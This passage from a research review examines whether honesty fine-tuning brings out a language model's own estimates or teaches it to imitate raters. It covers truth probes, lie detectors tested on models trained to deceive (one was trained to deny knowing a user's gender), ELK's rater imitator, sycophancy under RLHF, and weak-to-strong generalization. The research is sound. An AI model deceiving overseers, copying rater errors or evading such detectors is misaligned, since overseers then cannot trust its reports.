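All three models had already been post-trained to follow instructions, so ordinary post-training had evidently not brought out everything that a probe could find. But Gekhman and colleagues did not test the base models, so the gap might have been larger or smaller before post-training. They also did not test honesty fine-tuning.

### Why probes and outputs disagree

It is tempting to read such a gap as a model knowing the truth and saying something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, found that this describes few of the disagreements in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the answers that the models' output probabilities favoured with those favoured by a probe, and distinguished several patterns:

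- **Confabulation:** the output is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity:** the output does better on some questions and the probe on others.
- **"Deception":** the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues keep the quotation marks because they do not claim that the model intends to mislead anyone.

Most disagreements between the output and the probe occurred where one or both were uncertain. Confident contradictions were common in only one of the three question sets, CREAK, which consists of true and false assertions written by crowd workers. The probes also made many errors on that set. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. The outputs also contained information that the probes missed. On science exam questions, GPT-J's outputs were right 84.1% of the time and its probe 88.6%, but a weighted average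 of the two was right 90.5% of the time.

The comparison also favours the probe because a probe learns from many labelled examples, whereas the model has to answer without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs, its outputs became more accurate than the original model's probe on two of the three question sets, by 6.9% and 4.0%. The probe stayed ahead by 1.7% on the third. Gekhman and colleagues likewise trained the probes in *Inside-Out* but not the external scores.

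These models are very old, and the proportions may be different in current ones, but the distinction still applies to the supplement. If a model's outputs gave "it works" a probability of 0.71 and a probe gave it 0.3, both estimates would be fairly uncertain, so the difference between them would be weaker evidence of concealment than an output of 0.99 and a probe reading of 0.01.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

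Models may state some seemingly hidden knowledge if researchers ask differently. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this without probes in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia text up to just before the fact appeared. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question placed after the text. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct. The test for counting a fact as known was harder, because the model had to be right more than half the time on each of four questions without the surrounding text. Two were wordings of a direct question (where did Oasis first play?) and two were wordings of a reverse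 one (who first played at the Boardwalk?).

The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. When the models could reason before answering, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had encoded but not recalled, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. Most errors on facts like these therefore came from failed recall rather than missing knowledge.

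Rare facts showed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second. Making a model larger mainly helped it encode more facts. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became more common.

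The definitions create part of this gap, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model that passed each test independently 90% of the time would appear to encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴). Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the definitions probably distort the gap less than this. The results for reverse questions are more convincing because they do not depend on this difference in definitions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Yet across the models, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the answer appeared in a multiple-choice list, so the models could recognise links that they could not produce.

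Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge in the sense of *Inside-Out* may often consist of stored facts that the right prompt or context could bring out. If they are right, honesty fine-tuning could make a model more accurate without teaching it new facts, just by helping it recall stored ones across a wider range of questions.

This is less helpful for the supplement, because the test for encoding checks whether a model can reproduce a known passage, and the training text may not contain a passage that gives the estimate of 0.3. If researchers cut off a typical paper on the supplement just before its conclusion, the most probable completion would be that the supplement works. The test would detect the consensus in the training text and miss any estimate that the model had formed by combining other evidence.

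### Agreement with the record

Gekhman and colleagues took their correct answers from Wikidata, a public database, and Calderon and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia. A model therefore gets credit in these studies for agreeing with those sources.

Suppose that a database lists the supplement as effective. The question then has a single pair of answers, with "it works" marked correct and the other marked wrong. If the model's outputs favour "it works", its external K is 1. If a probe gives "it works" a probability of 0.3, its internal K is 0, so the probe's better estimate would count as missing knowledge. This problem hardly affects the results for spouses and record labels, where the database is almost always right. But those results show only that models hold more of the record than they state, not that they hold knowledge beyond it.

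The same problem arises when researchers train a probe. On settled questions, most documents usually support the true statements, so a probe that follows the truth and a probe that follows common opinion would fit the labels about equally well. For the supplement, one might return 0.3 and the other 0.71, and their scores on the training statements would not show which probe follows the truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, made this objection early on. They tested two probing methods, and both failed to generalise in very basic ways. As Schouten and colleagues recount, the probes failed on negated statements, even when the training data included negations. If "Paris is the capital of France" becomes "Paris is not the capital of France", a truth probe's output should switch from true to false. A probe that had only learned which names belong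 together might classify both sentences as true.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better data may not be enough, because truth is hard to isolate from everything that accompanies it, such as how widely people believe a sentence. They dispute the claim that these methods can measure a model's beliefs, but they do not conclude that models have none. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper, they argue that some recent arguments against models having beliefs rest on a philosophical mistake.

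### What else a probe might track

Irrelevant text can also affect a probe. Schouten and colleagues gave models premises followed by a conclusion, and measured how the probe's probability for the conclusion changed. In Llama 2 7B, one probe gave answers to school science questions an average probability of 0.50 without premises. Relevant premises raised this to 0.78 for correct answers and lowered it to 0.24 for wrong ones, as they should. But unrelated premises, and even strings of random characters, moved the probability about as far as the relevant ones. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced these errors by a third to a half. Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate what a model believes from what people commonly believe.

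In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for properties that a probe might mistake for truth. They had three models play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers from these characters and from the ordinary assistant. They then placed the assistant's true answer and the character's false one after the same instruction to play the character, so that a probe could not use the instruction to tell them apart. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed.

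To find out why, they built test sets in which truth and another property pointed in opposite directions:

- **Likelihood:** the model sees earlier questions with false answers, under a scoring rule that rewards falsehoods. A false answer to the next question then becomes more probable than the true one.
- **A character's belief:** the instructions name a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but do not tell the model to say so.
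- **Compliance:** the model has to calculate 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false one, "[11]", follows it.

Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the answer conflicted with an instruction. It passed all three tests and was the best at distinguishing the characters' falsehoods from the assistant's answers. Probes can therefore improve when researchers train them on examples that separate truth from whatever usually accompanies it.

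However, the new probe's target is what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues also dropped every question the assistant got wrong, so its answers always match the accepted truth in their tests. If post-training had taught a model to say that the supplement works, "it works" would count as the model's belief under this definition. The definition works well for detecting role-play, but it cannot show whether raters' beliefs have replaced the model's estimate.

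Sturgeon and colleagues come closer to separating truth from common belief. They studied 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin and a generic Renaissance adviser. For each character, they used false statements that people of the time would have accepted, such as the claim that an invisible aether carries light waves, and false statements on matching topics that those people would have rejected.

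In Llama 3.3 70B, a truth probe did not rate falsehoods that people had accepted higher than those they would have rejected, as it should have if the model stored "widely believed" and "true" as the same property. Its average score was −1.10 for the accepted falsehoods and −0.97 for the others, compared with +0.41 for statements that were accepted then and are still considered true. A separate probe could tell the two kinds of falsehood apart with 95.2% accuracy, which shows that the model represented the difference. That probe's direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. So a model can store what some group believed separately from its record of what is true.

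Telling the model to play one of the characters changed its answers much more than its truth scores. It asserted the errors of the period, but the truth probe still scored them close to other falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on answers in character, had it assert one of the period's errors, and then challenged it. It defended about 7% of the claims whose truth scores were one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The relationship is weak, but it suggests that the probe detects something that affects what the model does.

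An important limitation for the supplement is that Sturgeon and colleagues define "false" by modern consensus, and modern texts overwhelmingly reject the aether. Their truth direction might therefore represent what people believe today. They also acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood. A more direct test would use claims that most people still believed when the model's training text ended but that better evidence has since shown to be false. A probe that classified those claims as false would be detecting something other than consensus.

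### Claims about what a model believes

*Did you lie*, a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, examines how far researchers can rely on such readings. It distinguishes a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector will be useful as one auditing tool among many, even if it only detects something that tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that it will justify claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has that goal". Researchers would need something close to the strong version to show that honesty fine-tuning had brought out a model's own estimate.

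Testing a detector requires models that are known to be lying, which are hard to make. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe otherwise, but it may also have come to believe the claim or have learned the sentence as a reflex. Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively. For most families, they found little evidence that the models believed something other than what they said.

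They therefore trained 13 models from two versions of Qwen. One was trained to treat its user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate a story about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and uses feminine forms. When the user asks about their gender directly, it reasons that it should deny knowing and then does so. On new tasks where gender was relevant, the models built on the newer Qwen version acted on the trained belief 78% of the time, compared with 60% for those built on the older one.

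The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | What it reads | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
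| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge model | The model's written reasoning and answer | – | 0.82 |

The judge's score is inflated because the researchers kept only cases in which the belief was visible in the written reasoning. The probes' scores understate the signal that remains, because both probes still had a 0.75 chance of scoring a lie higher than an honest answer. The probes failed partly because the researchers had set the cut-off between "lie" and "honest" using ordinary answers.

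The detectors also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the same secret about gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did poorly even without any training to lie, so they apparently could not detect this kind of deception. The Did-You-Lie probe still reached 0.85 with the prompt, so its lower score on the trained models probably comes from the fine-tuning. In a before-and-after study of honesty training, a probe's reading may therefore change because the model's estimate has changed or because fine-tuning has made the estimate harder to read. Retraining the probe does not necessarily solve this, since the Did-You-Lie probe scored lower on the trained models even though the researchers had trained every detector afresh for each model.

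When a prompt told models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. But *Did you lie* concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, and that the weak hope remains plausible. The results for trained lying come from two closely related versions of one model. None of the models was trained to evade the detectors, and such training could make detection even harder.

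Validating a detector also involves a circularity that a better detector would not remove. To confirm that a detector works, researchers must first establish what a model believes, and they can do this only for beliefs that show up somewhere else. For the supplement, they could follow the example of the translation task and give the model work that depends on whether the supplement is effective without asking about it directly, such as predicting the result of a large new trial or deciding which of several treatments to study next. If the model's choices fitted a probability of about 0.3 while its direct answer was "yes", a probe reading of 0.3 would be much easier to believe.

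## In theory, what does training on raters' judgments teach a model to report?

Knowing a model's latent estimate exactly is not enough to predict how honesty fine-tuning will change its answers. If the model's estimate that the supplement works is 0.3 and most raters think it does work, the model's answer after training depends on which answers earn the most reward. If different kinds of model would earn the same reward, the answer also depends on which kind training happens to produce.

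### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem using an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show next from the footage so far and a planned series of actions. Under some plans, the diamond stays safe. Under others, a thief covers the camera with a screen showing the diamond in its place, then takes the diamond. The predicted footage looks the same either way, but a predictor that gets it right for the second kind of plan has presumably represented the theft somewhere in its computation.

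People who watch the footage cannot see the difference. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on situations simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two very different reporters would fit those labels:

- The **direct reporter** finds what the predictor's computation implies about the diamond and puts it into words.
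- The **rater imitator** takes only the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

In the simple situations, anyone who watches the footage can tell what happened, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When the thief uses the screen, the direct reporter answers that the diamond is gone and the rater imitator answers that it is safe. The training data contain no cases like this, because people can only label cases they can judge.

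In the supplement example, the rater sees published papers instead of footage. A rater who reads only the papers concludes that the supplement works, but a model that also accounts for the labs' publishing habits estimates that it probably doesn't.

Christiano and colleagues consider two ways to get better judgments from raters. One person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then label the footage with what really happened. AI assistants could also explain to the raters what is going on. Either method would expose a model that imitates a careless observer, but not one that imitates the best-informed person who supplies labels. If statisticians who understand publication bias rated the answers about supplements, a model imitating them would answer correctly about the supplements but still repeat their errors on other subjects.

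### Which is easier to learn?

When two models have the same loss, which one training produces depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others. Christiano's essay *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives the case for optimism, which is that there may be a simple way to translate a model's picture of the world into ordinary language, in which case training could easily find it. Christiano says many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect something like this.

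The essay also gives a reason to expect the opposite. A model that already has to predict people can reuse that ability to predict its raters, but it may have to learn a new ability to put its own conclusions into words. This concern applies especially to language models, because a base model is trained entirely to predict what people write.

Imitating raters might be simpler than reporting directly, even for a model that had never learned about people. The rater imitator needs a description of how people reason, and the size of that description does not depend on the model. The direct reporter needs rules that connect the model's concepts to human ones, and these can grow as the model's picture of the world becomes more detailed. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. They imagine people there who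 see only rough counts of living cells and think in terms of objects that move, grow or collide. A model that tracks every cell must store the full cell pattern of each kind of object to report directly, but it can imitate the people using only the rules by which they expect objects to behave. The patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells in an object and the rules grow more slowly, so imitation becomes simpler for large enough objects.

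That argument relies on a wide gap between the model's concepts and people's. The gap seems much smaller for a question about a supplement, because a language model learned from human text what it means for a treatment to work. The truth probes described earlier also suggest that a direct reporter might be simple, since a single direction in a model's activations separates many true statements from false ones. But Sturgeon and colleagues could read just as simply whether people of a past era would have accepted a claim, so the information needed to imitate raters also seems easy to access. Neither side of the simplicity argument is strong enough to settle the question for language models.

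Christiano and colleagues do not claim to settle the question either. They want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a training method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it would fail. Their examples are good reasons not to rely on getting a direct reporter, but they do not measure how often training would produce an imitator.

### What it costs to disagree with the raters

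So far the raters have been right about every training question. Once they make mistakes, the two models have different losses, because the rater imitator copies the mistakes and the direct reporter does not.

Suppose that the model answers with a probability *q* that the supplement works, and that 70% of the labels are "true". Its average loss is

L(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

With the natural logarithm, the loss is measured in nats. It is lowest, at 0.611 nats, when *q* equals 0.7, the raters' share. A model that honestly answers with its own estimate of 0.3 has a loss of 0.950 nats on this question, which is 0.339 nats above the minimum.

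Log loss does not itself discourage honesty. A forecaster minimizes expected log loss by stating the correct probability of the event being scored, which here is a rater's label. If the labels instead recorded whether the supplement works, the two figures would swap, and by its own estimate the model would expect a loss of 0.611 nats for answering 0.3 and 0.950 for answering 0.7.

The cost rises steeply as the model's disagreement with the raters grows. It also rises if the developers replace the raters' individual labels with the majority answer, so that every label is "true":

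| Model's latent estimate | Cost of stating it when 70% of labels are "true" (nats) | Cost of stating it when every label is "true" (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.022 | 0.511 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.693 |
| 0.3 | 0.339 | 1.204 |
| 0.01 | 2.616 | 4.605 |

Using a majority vote to clean up noisy labels more than triples the penalty for honesty when the model's own estimate is 0.3, because the labels no longer record that 30% of the raters disagreed.

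Suppose that one training question in a hundred is like the supplement question, with split labels, and that the model agrees with its raters on the rest. Honestly reporting its own estimate then adds only about 0.003 nats to the model's average loss. Reporting the raters' belief still minimizes the loss, but the gain is so small that a short training run might make little progress towards it.

One way to judge the size of this pressure is to compare it with the difference in simplicity between the direct reporter and the imitator. Over 10,000 examples, the direct reporter's total loss is higher by 34 nats, or 49 bits, which is about the information in six characters of plain text. A method that minimized complexity plus total loss would still select the direct reporter if it were simpler than the imitator by more than 49 bits. With a million examples, it would have to be simpler by about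 4,900 bits. Neural network training does not minimize this sum, but the comparison shows that the amount of training matters, because any advantage in simplicity is fixed while the extra loss grows with every example on which the raters err.

Training also pushes strongly on the model's answer to the supplement question, even though the average penalty is small. When the model answers 0.3, each "true" label pushes its log-odds up with a strength of 0.7, and each "false" label pushes them down with a strength of 0.3. With 70% of labels "true", the net push is 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.4 upwards per label, on a scale where the strongest possible push is 1. A model might therefore learn the raters' answer about supplements as an exception and keep reporting its own estimates elsewhere, rather than learn to imitate raters in general.

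The loss is also the same whether the model keeps its estimate at 0.3 and answers 0.7 or its estimate rises to 0.7.

Christiano and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for how many errors are tolerable. If 10,000 examples are enough to train a direct reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is clearly safe, presumably because the data would probably contain no errors at all. One question in a hundred is at least a hundred times too many by this standard, although the standard is deliberately cautious and a higher rate would not necessarily produce an imitator. They also suggest ways to reduce the damage:

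- Developers could penalize an answer only when raters are confident that another answer is better.
- An AI critic could point out ways in which the raters might be wrong.
- Developers could find the few examples that most strongly push the model towards imitation, then recheck or remove them.

The first of these would probably help with the supplement, because a 70–30 split is not a confident verdict. It would not fix errors that raters make unanimously and confidently. Christiano and colleagues still consider faulty labels easier to manage than an inductive bias towards imitation.

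### Ratings with a penalty for change

Reinforcement learning from ratings works differently, because developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the best possible result of such training. For a question with two possible answers, it is

new odds = starting odds × e^(*β* × reward gap)

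The reward gap is how much more reward one answer earns than the other. The number *β* sets how strongly reward influences training, with a higher *β* meaning a weaker penalty for changing the model. Under the usual method of learning rewards from comparisons, the gap equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first answer. If 70% of raters prefer "it works", the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, and each unit of *β* multiplies the model's odds of giving that answer by 7/3.

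| Starting probability of "it works" | After training, *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 | *β* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The optimum here combines the starting model's estimate with the raters' judgments. With a starting probability of 0.3 and *β* = 1, the model ends at 0.5, between its own estimate and the raters' 70%. Stronger training raises that probability above 70% and close to certainty.

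The starting probability is what the model would have answered before fine-tuning, which may not be its latent estimate. If the model has been repeating the conclusion of most papers, it starts at 0.71, and the penalty for change keeps it near that answer just as it would keep it near an honest 0.3. The penalty therefore limits how far the raters can move the model, but it doesn't help bring out an estimate the model wasn't already stating.

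Confidence also has opposite effects in the two kinds of training. A model that starts at 0.01 hardly moves when *β* is 1, because it almost never produces the answer the raters would reward. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability, so it is close to zero when the model is confident. Fine-tuning on example answers supplies the raters' answer whether or not the model would have produced it, so the training loss is largest when the model confidently disagrees with the raters.

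Shapira and colleagues also checked whether real reward models, which stand in for raters during training, score false answers higher than true ones. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies received more reward on average. They then had a model produce several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the kept reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average reward, and less often on the others.

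This supports the theory's basic claim that optimization moves answers towards whatever the reward favours, whether or not it is true. But the experiment measured agreement with a user, not with raters' beliefs about the world. Raters might reward agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's misconception, and only in the second case would training teach the model the raters' beliefs.

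### Two theorems about optimal agents

Friedl and colleagues formalize the argument with a model of training in which an agent sees some observations and a question, then gives an answer. An evaluator with its own observations forms a best guess about the correct answer. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. They call an agent robustly capable if it gets the highest possible expected reward under every training condition.

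If the evaluator is always right, this arrangement rewards honesty. They give the example of a football referee who earns a reward for every decision that an infallible video review confirms. The referee can't be certain that each decision is right, but does best by always making the call that seems most likely to be right.

By the first theorem, if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and gives the evaluator's answer. A mistake is learnable if, on some training question, the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.

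The reason, given in the supplement, is that "yes" earns 0.7 on average and the honest "no" only 0.3, as in the earlier example of preference ratings. An agent that answers "no" therefore earns less than it could.

Random errors do not have this effect. If a rater knows the right answer but presses the wrong button 20% of the time, the right answer is still the best guess about what the rater will choose. Similarly, in Krestnikov's experiments, a single false rule competed with the truth much more successfully than random errors did. Random errors can still distort stated probabilities. With the same 20% error rate, the optimal probability of "yes" under log loss would fall from 1 to 0.8 for a question whose answer is certainly "yes".

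The proof also has to rule out an honest mistake, in which the agent says "yes" because it believes it. Friedl and colleagues rely on an earlier result that an agent which performs optimally under enough different conditions must have learned how its environment works. Their proof therefore also assumes that the agent makes a single decision for a single reward, that its answer affects nothing else that matters to the reward, and that the best answer depends on how the environment behaves. Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" such environments. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which excludes the mismatch of concepts in the Game of Life example.

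**The second theorem** concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer correctly labels the simple programs used in training as working or faulty, but would miss subtle faults in harder ones. "Say whether the program works" and "say what the engineer would think" are then equally good strategies throughout training, and their answers differ only on the harder programs. If the training method does not favor one robustly capable agent over another, it may produce one that says what the engineer would think.

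Here "indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, the method could return either agent. The theorem therefore doesn't give the probability that training produces an imitator, which could be close to zero or close to one.

Friedl and colleagues compare the problem with auctions, in which the right rules can make it profitable for people to bid what the item is worth to them. The auctioneer can rely on these rules because they apply to every bid. A deployed model usually receives no reward for a particular answer, so developers have to hope that the habits it learned in training continue without rewards.

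### From optimal agents to real fine-tuning

The first theorem applies only to agents that reach the optimum, and an honest agent can come extremely close. Suppose again that one question in a hundred is like the supplement, and that the agent's answers match the evaluator's on all the others. The imitator earns an average of 0.997 and the honest agent 0.993. So the theorem does not exclude a completely honest agent that falls 0.4% short of the maximum reward. Developers stop fine-tuning long before they could rule out a shortfall that small, and some honesty training is very brief, such as that of Li and colleagues, who used only 770 conversations.

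The second theorem depends on indifference, which is doubtful for a pretrained model. Fine-tuning adjusts a network that already represents many things, and it probably favours solutions that build on those representations. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides some evidence from models that misbehave on a wide range of questions after fine-tuning on a narrow task. The models' activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well or badly they would behave afterwards. So a model's existing representations seem to influence how new training generalizes.

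But the result comes from research on misbehaviour, and it does not show whether honesty training would teach a model to report its own estimate or its raters' beliefs. A pretrained model may already contain both a signal for truth and a good model of popular opinion, and fine-tuning could build on either. To avoid the second theorem's conclusion, developers would need evidence that their starting model favours direct reporting, not just that it favours some way of answering.

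Both theorems also assume that developers base rewards only on what the model does. Developers could instead look inside the network and penalize signs of imitation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one way to do this, using the example of a thief who puts up the screen faster and faster until the movement fits between two camera frames. The direct reporter would say every time that the diamond was gone, but the rater imitator would suddenly switch to saying that it was safe once the camera missed the movement, although almost nothing about the theft had changed. Developers could therefore penalize reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly.

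The Alignment Research Center objects that a small change to a predictor's internal state can greatly change what that state means. If the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, adding "not" to one would barely alter its state but would reverse the sentence's meaning. The organisation found objections to all the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries. Several of these objections depend on imitation being much simpler than direct reporting, so they would be weaker if a language model's concepts are easy to translate.

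In theory, rewarding answers that raters approve of cannot guarantee that a model will report its own estimate, but it need not install the raters' beliefs either. Where raters make errors that the model can predict, each additional example of those errors pushes its answers towards theirs. A long enough training run with little penalty for change should bring the model close to giving whatever answers the raters would approve of. In a short run with few such errors, its answers depend more on what it reported beforehand, which may have been its own estimate, the consensus of its training corpus or something else. If this account is right, models should copy raters more as training gets longer and the labels contain more predictable errors. Researchers can test this by training models on labels they know to be wrong.

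## When the labels are wrong, does the trained model copy the errors?

To find out whether models copy their raters' errors, researchers can train a model on wrong labels and compare its answers with the truth. Since 2023 they have mostly used a small language model in place of the raters. It labels the examples, sometimes wrongly, and a larger model learns from those labels. If the larger model becomes more accurate than the labels, it can't simply have copied them.

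### A small model as the rater

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this design at OpenAI, using base models from the GPT-4 family. For each task they took four steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on true labels.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples and got some of them wrong.
3. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
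4. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on true labels, to find the best score it could reach.

Weak-to-strong generalization means that the student outperforms its supervisor. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (best score − supervisor's score)

In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that got 56.6% of the test images right. A newer vision model got 74.9% right when trained on true labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. With AlexNet's labels, it therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with true labels, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 41.5%.

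The results for language models depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | With a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | A training term that rewards confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models are close in size | Falls | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
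| Choosing the better chat reply | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly constant | First training the student to predict the text of the replies |

The last task most resembles the preference ratings that developers use, and it had the worst results. Its "true" labels are also people's preferences, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict human raters, who may be wrong.

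### How a student can outperform its labels

Burns and colleagues suggest that the student already represents the task from pretraining, and that fine-tuning makes the relevant concept more prominent. To test this, they trained a probe with true labels on the student's activations before fine-tuning. It averaged 72% accuracy, while full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%. After they fine-tuned the student on the weak labels instead, a new probe trained with true labels reached 78%, clearly better than the student's own answers. Training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations, even where the student did not give them.

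The student also seems to have trouble fitting the supervisor's mistakes, though it does copy some of them. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must share its errors on at least 10% of questions. Burns and colleagues often found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to learn them.

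The confidence term in the table builds on this by rewarding the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, it raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. For the supplement, it would push the student further towards its initial answer, which means a firm "no" if it started at 0.3 or a firm "yes" if it started by repeating the 71% of papers.

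Later mathematical work proves that students can outperform their supervisors, but only under certain conditions. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups the earlier proofs by whether they assume a student with more capacity than its supervisor, stronger or different constraints against overfitting, or training that stops early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple networks in which only the last layer learns. For one kind of target, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth. With other targets or stopping times, the student's advantage can shrink or disappear.

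*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) gives a more intuitive mechanism for how a student can avoid copying its supervisor's errors. Its artificial images contain an easy clue to the right label, a hard clue, or both. The supervisor can't use the hard clue, so it does no better than guessing on images with only that clue. In one simulation these made up 30% of the images, and the supervisor was right about 85% of the time. But it correctly labelled the images with both clues, and the student learned the hard clue from those and, at its best, was almost always right.

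Something similar could happen with treatments. Raters might correctly reject treatments that failed in famous trials, and the papers on those treatments might also show signs of selective publication. A model could learn the signs from these cases and apply them to the supplement. However, the most obvious clue about the supplement, that most papers support it, is misleading, whereas the easy clue in the artificial images never is.

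The student in this simulation also starts with random weights, so it has no earlier estimate for training to bring out. It beats its supervisor only by finding a pattern in the correct labels. A high PGR alone therefore doesn't show that training brought out something the model already knew.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) comes closer to proving that training can do this. In its two-layer networks, each task has its own direction in the space of inputs. Pretraining gives the student a small region that contains the task's direction but doesn't identify the direction. Training on the supervisor's outputs lets the student find it, and the number of examples needed depends on the size of that region rather than the whole space. Under further conditions, the student also keeps what it had already learned about other tasks.

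The proof assumes a supervisor that is accurate on its own task, and the supervisor's errors limit the student's guaranteed precision. The student surpasses the supervisor by keeping abilities the supervisor never had, so the theorem does not show that the student corrects the supervisor's mistakes. If the raters' answers reflected what most people accept instead of what is true, the same process would presumably bring out the model's knowledge of popular opinion.

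### Scattered and patterned errors

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training labels are wrong and that the student learns the most common answer on each subject. If the errors are spread evenly, 90% of the labels on every subject are correct and the student gets every question right. Now suppose instead that 120 of the questions are about useless supplements and that all 100 wrong labels are on those questions. The student learns that supplements work, gets all 120 questions wrong and ends up 88% accurate, compared with 90% for its labels.

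Burns and colleagues compared random and patterned errors on science questions, using simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They first trained a student on labels from a supervisor that had only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they used equally accurate labels with random errors instead, the student was much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random errors to the supervisor's labels. The student came close to the supervisor's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the patterned ones.

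Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe this split exactly for a simple class of linear students and squared error:

student's error = error it would have with true labels + the part of the supervisor's error it can represent

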